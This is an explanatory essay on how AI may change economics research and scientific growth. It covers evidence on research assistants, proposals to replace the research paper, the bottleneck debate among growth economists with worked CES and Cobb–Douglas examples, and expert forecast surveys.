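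The junior economists used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, so the senior ones seem to have gained more from each use. Bryan would expect this if AI does the routine work and experienced people have better taste. But senior economists also have reputations, co-authors and, like Gans, lists of undeveloped ideas, and any of these could produce the same result.

Research assistants are a more direct test of what happens to junior people when AI can do routine work. They are often students or recent graduates, and they clean data, write code and run the first estimates in return for modest pay, training and a recommendation letter. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, collected 56,585 papers from 24 working-paper series and recorded whom the authors thanked and whether they said they had used AI. He then compared papers by the same economist issued since 2023.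 Economists thanked 0.548 more named assistants in papers that disclosed AI use than in the others, where the average was 0.83. The papers that disclosed AI use were also about five pages longer, mostly in the appendix. Economists thanked more assistants only when they had used AI for work such as coding, data or analysis, and not when they had used it only for writing.

Fourie uses a short formula, *h* = *e* × *x*, to explain how AI could have this effect. The scope of a study is *x*, the hours of assistant work that each unit of scope requires are *e*, and the total hours are *h*. AI lowers *e*, but economists choose a larger *x* because each extra analysis takes less work. If AI halves *e*, total hours rise only if the scope more than doubles.

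His data can't show that this is what happened. Economists may both use AI and hire more people on their most ambitious projects, without either causing the other. An acknowledgment also doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, and most of the useful variation in disclosure comes from the equivalent of three or four series.

Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, studied 11,718 NBER papers and found that the share thanking a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after it. Part of this decline may be a return to normal, because the share was unusually high in 2021 and 2022. The share fell much more in the NBER's series on econometrics and methods, where it had been between 29 and 52 percent every year from 2018 to 2025. In 2026, only 2 of the 28 papers in that series thanked an assistant, while 8 disclosed AI use.

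Methods papers involve a lot of derivation and code, so if Bryan is right, an early effect should appear there. But the sample is tiny, and Wallsten noticed the drop only after looking through every program. The same authors still thanked assistants in 39 percent of their 18 other NBER papers that year. The asset pricing program also had a large decline, of 10 points, and none of its papers disclosed AI use in 2026.

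Neither Fourie nor Wallsten found a large fall in credited assistants through October 2026. This is weak evidence about the next few years, since papers appear long after the work is done and agents that can carry out a whole empirical task arrived only in 2025. Wallsten's own method may be a better guide, since he had Claude do the study under his direction, including reading the acknowledgments, and had ChatGPT replicate it. Neither study directly tests Bryan's prediction, which is about jobs for new PhDs.

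Even if economists keep hiring assistants, the assistants may learn less. Fourie points out that someone who builds a dataset from raw files learns to spot anomalies, while someone who only reviews an AI's polished output may not. Kiesling also worries that economics will lose the small tasks through which young scholars develop judgment. Bryan suggests that taste comes mainly from reading, in which case students could acquire it without those tasks. But if taste also comes from handling data, AI is removing part of the training for the skill he expects to be scarce.

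### What will replace the research paper?

Bryan expects universities to change slowly, but he thinks research papers will change within a couple of years. Authors would release all their data, code and lab notes in a form that AI can read. They would also offer the paper at several lengths, such as forty, five and three pages, along with a partly AI-generated version of a hundred pages containing everything an AI might need. Another version would let readers ask questions, and the papers on Bryan's website already have a chat interface that runs on Google's Gemini Flash. He argues that the extra versions take almost no effort compared with writing the original paper.

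Fradkin asked whether good writing would then matter less, since people read the growth theorist Chad Jones partly because he writes crisply. Bryan thought little would be lost. He said that the average economist writes terribly and that journals do almost no editing for readability.

He also wants a new journal of innovation economics. Researchers won't send good work to an unknown journal because it wouldn't help them get tenure, so Bryan would select papers that other journals have already published. He would appoint a board of thirty leading economists of innovation and AI, and the journal would include a paper once three of them said they would have accepted it at a top field journal. The journal would link to the free working paper and pay a professional writer for a 1,500-word article on why the work matters.

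This would put expert taste to use with little effort, and it might help readers who have too much to read. It would not help the editors and referees who must first handle the many manuscripts. It could also give a second endorsement to papers with undetected errors, like the ones Toda studied, unless the board rechecked the proofs.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, would go further. In Marginal Revolution's *When will “the research paper” disappear in economics?* (March 2026), he suggested that authors could submit only a dataset and code, from which each reader would generate the paper they wanted. He wondered whether universities should give tenure to people who build such systems, which he calls "boxes". In Marginal Revolution's *Will AI kill the research paper?* (May 2026), he imagined a button that updates a macroeconomics paper with the latest data, and another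 that reruns it with five other plausible specifications. Researchers at the Federal Reserve might spend their careers improving one box that answers questions about monetary policy.

In Bryan's scheme, the author still decides what the paper claims and readers choose how to receive it, while in Cowen's the results keep changing. The specification button could be valuable because readers would see at once how fragile a result was, but it would also let them pick the answer they liked. It is also unclear what a referee would approve or who would be responsible for a mistake. Cowen would also let AI judge which papers are best. If AI can do that well, Bryan's students can't count on taste to protect their careers.

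The present system is already under strain. Researchers in many fields, including economics, post papers on the server arXiv before peer review. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a "stopgap" and explained that AI had removed the practical limit on how fast one person could produce papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those from September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

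The cap applies regardless of quality. Someone with a system like Furman's could use up a month's allowance in a day, while a person who posts one careless paper a month would never reach the limit. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), the server received about 42,000 papers in October, more than in the month before the cap. So much of the growth probably comes from people who post only one or two papers a month, and a limit on the most prolific authors won't stop it.

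## Would automated research make science and the economy grow much faster?

If AI can do much of an economist's work, it can probably do much of a chemist's or an engineer's desk work too. That could affect the economy far more than any change within economics departments. On Justified Posteriors, Bryan called AI's effect on science "the whole game" and said the book he most wants to read would explain it, including the roles of robotics and of AI improving itself.

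Bryan says an AI that can prove major theorems can presumably also do research on sensors, actuators and batteries. Better parts could lead to better robots, which could run laboratories without people. But he says none of this implies that growth will take off, because the outcome depends on which steps stay slow. He therefore wants economists to estimate production functions for robotics and particular sciences instead of timing people on ten-minute tasks. For battery research, an estimate might show how many more good batteries would come from doubling the number of ideas, and how many from doubling the number of test benches.

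Bryan thinks a company could well spend $10 million to work out how to allocate $10 billion, for example between AI for mathematics and AI for biology. Fradkin answered that nobody needs an economist to see that medicine is a promising use of AI, because it's clear from each sector's share of GDP. A sector's share of GDP indicates the size of its market, but not whether cheaper ideas would bring new drugs sooner.

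The same estimates would help with the science policy questions in Bryan's review, which Cameron quotes in *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI*. Besides patents, Bryan asks how far governments should allow trade secrets "in an AI-driven intelligence explosion", and what the main American funders of medical and basic research should do differently. If ideas become plentiful and experiments stay scarce, a funding agency should probably spend more on laboratories and clinical trials and less on people who think of hypotheses. Secrecy would also do more harm, because firms that can't see each other's failed experiments will repeat them.

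### The bottleneck argument

Bryan says that production combines complements "in some CES or Cobb-Douglas function", and that a few bottlenecks are enough to stall growth. Both functions are standard ways to model production. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and the elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity is one.

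The following illustration, which is not Bryan's, shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose discoveries require ideas (*X*) and experiments (*E*), with equal weight, and both start at 1. AI then multiplies ideas by 10 while experiments stay the same. If the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of one half, output is their harmonic mean:

2 / (1/*X* + 1/*E*) = 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82

Under Cobb–Douglas, output is √(*X* × *E*) = √10 = 3.16. The two formulas give very different answers as AI keeps improving:

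| Ideas multiplied by | Discoveries, elasticity of one half | Discoveries, Cobb–Douglas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 31.6 |
| Any amount | never more than 2 | no ceiling |

So Bryan's conclusion follows from only one of the two functions he names. Growth stalls only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one. Under Cobb–Douglas, where it equals one, if ideas grew by 20 percent a year, discoveries would grow by about 9.5 percent a year for as long as that continued. Extra bottlenecks would slow this growth without stopping it. With ten equally weighted inputs, a tenfold increase in one raises output by only 26 percent, but further increases still help.

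The elasticity surely differs between fields, since drug developers need thousands of patients while mathematicians don't even need a laboratory. The ceiling also assumes that AI doesn't increase the second input. If robots doubled the number of experiments, the ceiling in the illustration would rise from 2 to 4. Much of the debate about AI and growth is therefore about whether AI can also speed up the slowest steps.

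### How growth economists disagree

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Bryan is near the low end, as is Chad Jones of Stanford. Jones says AI is probably "the most transformative technology of the modern era" but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

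Jones calls the slow steps "weak links". He calculates that if machines could do an unlimited amount of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 50 percent. The harmonic formula gives the same figure, because when an input with a weight of one third becomes unlimited, output rises to 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times its original level.

Jones and Tonetti put weak links into a full model of the economy, in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. They fitted it to historical data, which show machines improving at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth accelerates in the model, but very slowly, because the tasks still left to people hold back total output even after machines do most tasks. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration,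 and 19 percent higher by 2060.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. General-purpose robots could take over the remaining tasks, and the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from today's AI. This is a good objection to a forecast that runs to 2060. But some weak links aren't human, such as the time cells take to grow or the five years needed to measure a drug's five-year effect.

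Bryan's colleague Ajay Agrawal, with McHale and Oettl, divides research into four stages in *AI in Science* (2026): finding a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They expect AI to help most where scientists must search a huge number of combinations, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already does in predicting protein structures. They expect human judgment to remain necessary for at least ten years or so, especially where data are sparse. They also warn that experiments and clinical trials could keep the overall gains small for a long time.

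Their formula is more optimistic than that warning. They write the productivity of science as *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*, with one term for each stage. Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold improvement in design makes science ten times as productive even if testing doesn't improve. A poor stage lowers the total but doesn't limit how far improvements in other stages can raise it. If trials are a bottleneck in the sense that Jones and Bryan intend, the formula would have to be different.

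Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is the best-known skeptic. He estimates that over ten years AI will raise GDP by a total of at most 0.9 percent and total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital) by at most 0.55 percent. He leaves out revolutionary effects on science because he thinks they are unlikely within ten years. His estimates therefore cover only AI's effect on existing work and don't show whether automated research would make growth much faster.

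Anton Korinek, whose guide to AI agents is popular among economists, has explored the opposite possibility. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 review of theoretical models by Philip Trammell and Korinek. In some of these models, AI automates both production and research, each feeds the other, and growth keeps speeding up without settling at a steady rate.

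AI research could produce such a loop by itself. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, so doubling its efficiency also doubles the research effort. If each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. But if each doubling is three times as hard as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows.

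The loop also needs computing power for experiments, and if that computing power strongly complements research effort, the ceiling applies again. Outside the AI industry, people still have to put the ideas to use. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that economic models usually predict more growth from more researchers, although the world has already added a great many. Korinek's explosion is therefore possible only if AI removes each new bottleneck about as fast as it appears.

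### Getting discoveries into use

Adoption, which Bryan divides into four stages, adds a further delay after the discovery. Most scientific advances that could transform the economy need the fourth stage, in which outsiders such as regulators and suppliers must change too. He says that AI has changed how people write software, but that it is hard to find an organization that has completed even the second stage by changing how it buys software.

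Bryan's favorite modern example is Waymo. He says anyone who sits in one of its cars for a minute can tell that it drives more safely than a person. His older example is electric light. The benefit was obvious as soon as Thomas Edison switched on the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but electric street lighting still spread slowly. In medicine, Bryan expects AI to make cheap personalized treatments much sooner than regulators will let anyone sell them, and he thinks that delay is bad.

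Fradkin objected that people will find a way to get something as valuable as a cure for cancer, and that some rich patients already take unapproved treatments. Fradkin added that governments could create zones with no restrictions on AI, which would out-produce everywhere else. Bryan replied that certain Chinese peptides are obviously good at treating the most expensive problem in medicine, but nobody can buy them legally, even in China.

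The peptides are a poor example. Bryan joked that people in San Francisco keep them in the fridge, which suggests the law has not stopped determined buyers. Regulators have also approved peptide drugs, such as semaglutide for weight loss, once trials showed they worked. Some of what Bryan counts as regulatory delay is the time needed to find out whether a treatment is safe, and AI can shorten that time only if it can predict trial results.

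He is more convincing about cars. He expects that in 2035 all of the world's 500 largest cities will have different safety rules for self-driving cars than for human drivers, and says he would not be surprised if ten or more banned self-driving cars. Fradkin agreed about the rules but pointed out that Uber entered cities where it was illegal and became so popular that politicians gave in. That worked because customers could try the service before anyone approved it, which will seldom be possible with a new drug or an automated chemical plant.

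### What the surveys forecast

A couple of years before the podcast, an AI lab invited Bryan, Fradkin and a few other economists to meet its computer scientists, who asked how much AI would raise productivity in the short run. The economists answered that it might add 1 percentage point a year through 2030, though Bryan then corrected this to less than 1 point. In June 2026 he said the forecast had been right so far.

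GDP is an awkward test of AI's economic effect, because building data centers raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites Jason Furman's estimate that roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom.

Bryan often refers to two forecasting projects. He worked on one, the study by Karger and colleagues, which the podcast's hosts had also discussed in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. He is an academic adviser to the other project, which he does not name. It may be the panel run by Murphy and colleagues, which polls 339 experts every month.

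Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts in general, and then for forecasts that assumed "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. These are the median forecasts of annual US growth, in percent:

| Group | All things considered, 2025–2029 | All things considered, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
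| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

On the podcast, Bryan described the median forecast as about one percentage point more growth a year than official projections. That is right for 2050, for which the only two comparable forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. For the years to 2030, the difference is about half a point, since most official and private forecasts are close to 2 percent. The difference may not all be due to AI, since the economists could also disagree with the official forecasters about immigration, trade or anything else that affects growth.

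The groups' growth forecasts differ most for 2050 after rapid AI progress, where the AI experts' median is 1.8 percentage points above the economists'. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in this scenario would be below 1 percent. Bryan thinks a forecast of 1 percent growth in such a world is "a little crazy", because it is hard to write down a model with bottlenecks that strong. He suggests that some respondents may have expected governments to ban the robots, since the scenario describes what AI can do and not what people allow. Benzell said he had lowered his own forecast because of a greater risk of war.

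Disagreement about AI's abilities explains only 5.2 percent of the variance in economic forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how AI with the same abilities would affect the economy. This supports Bryan's view that economists should study the production function, since better forecasts of AI's abilities would not resolve the disagreement.

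The survey may be the best set of estimates for some time, as Cowen thinks, but only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the final 69 economists came from the group of famous ones. The respondents also saw historical data before answering, which may have pulled their forecasts toward past trends. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance, so it hardly affects their median growth forecast for 2030. That forecast partly reflects their view that autonomous researchers probably won't arrive by then.

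### Bryan's marker for automated AI research

Bryan likes to ask senior people at AI labs when AI will produce a result as important to the next model as the Chinchilla scaling law. DeepMind published that law in 2022, after training more than 400 models to find the best way to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Their answers range from 2027 to 2029. He would also count an autonomous proof that settles a problem like Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions.

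Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040 at 60 percent, though a quarter of the experts put it above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent.

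Bryan sets a higher standard than that survey question, because he would count only a proof that AI found by itself. This is hard to establish, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but not who chose the problem or how much people steered the search. Bryan's own proof with the polytope theorem would not qualify, because he saw how to use the theorem himself.

Bryan's question to the laboratories is about building the next model, and even a fully autonomous proof would not answer it. A theorem has an exact statement, and a computer can check the proof in seconds. Finding the Chinchilla law took hundreds of expensive training runs, and its value depended on whether it held for larger models. AI could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and still depend on scarce computing power for AI research.

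Bryan says a Chinchilla-level result from AI would mean a substantial speed-up in research, beyond what researchers gain from coding faster with AI. It would not mean that AI did all the research on the next model.

Automation could speed up research substantially without causing explosive growth. If agents eliminated half of a project's hours and the other hours stayed the same, the project would finish only twice as fast. For the speed-up to keep growing, agents would also have to take over the remaining work, including choosing which experiments get computing power.

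Laboratory science has the most bottlenecks and the widest range of expectations. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who hopes to cut the time it takes to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Designing a drug faster doesn't shorten the trials that follow. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The most optimistic quarter expected more than half, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10 percent.
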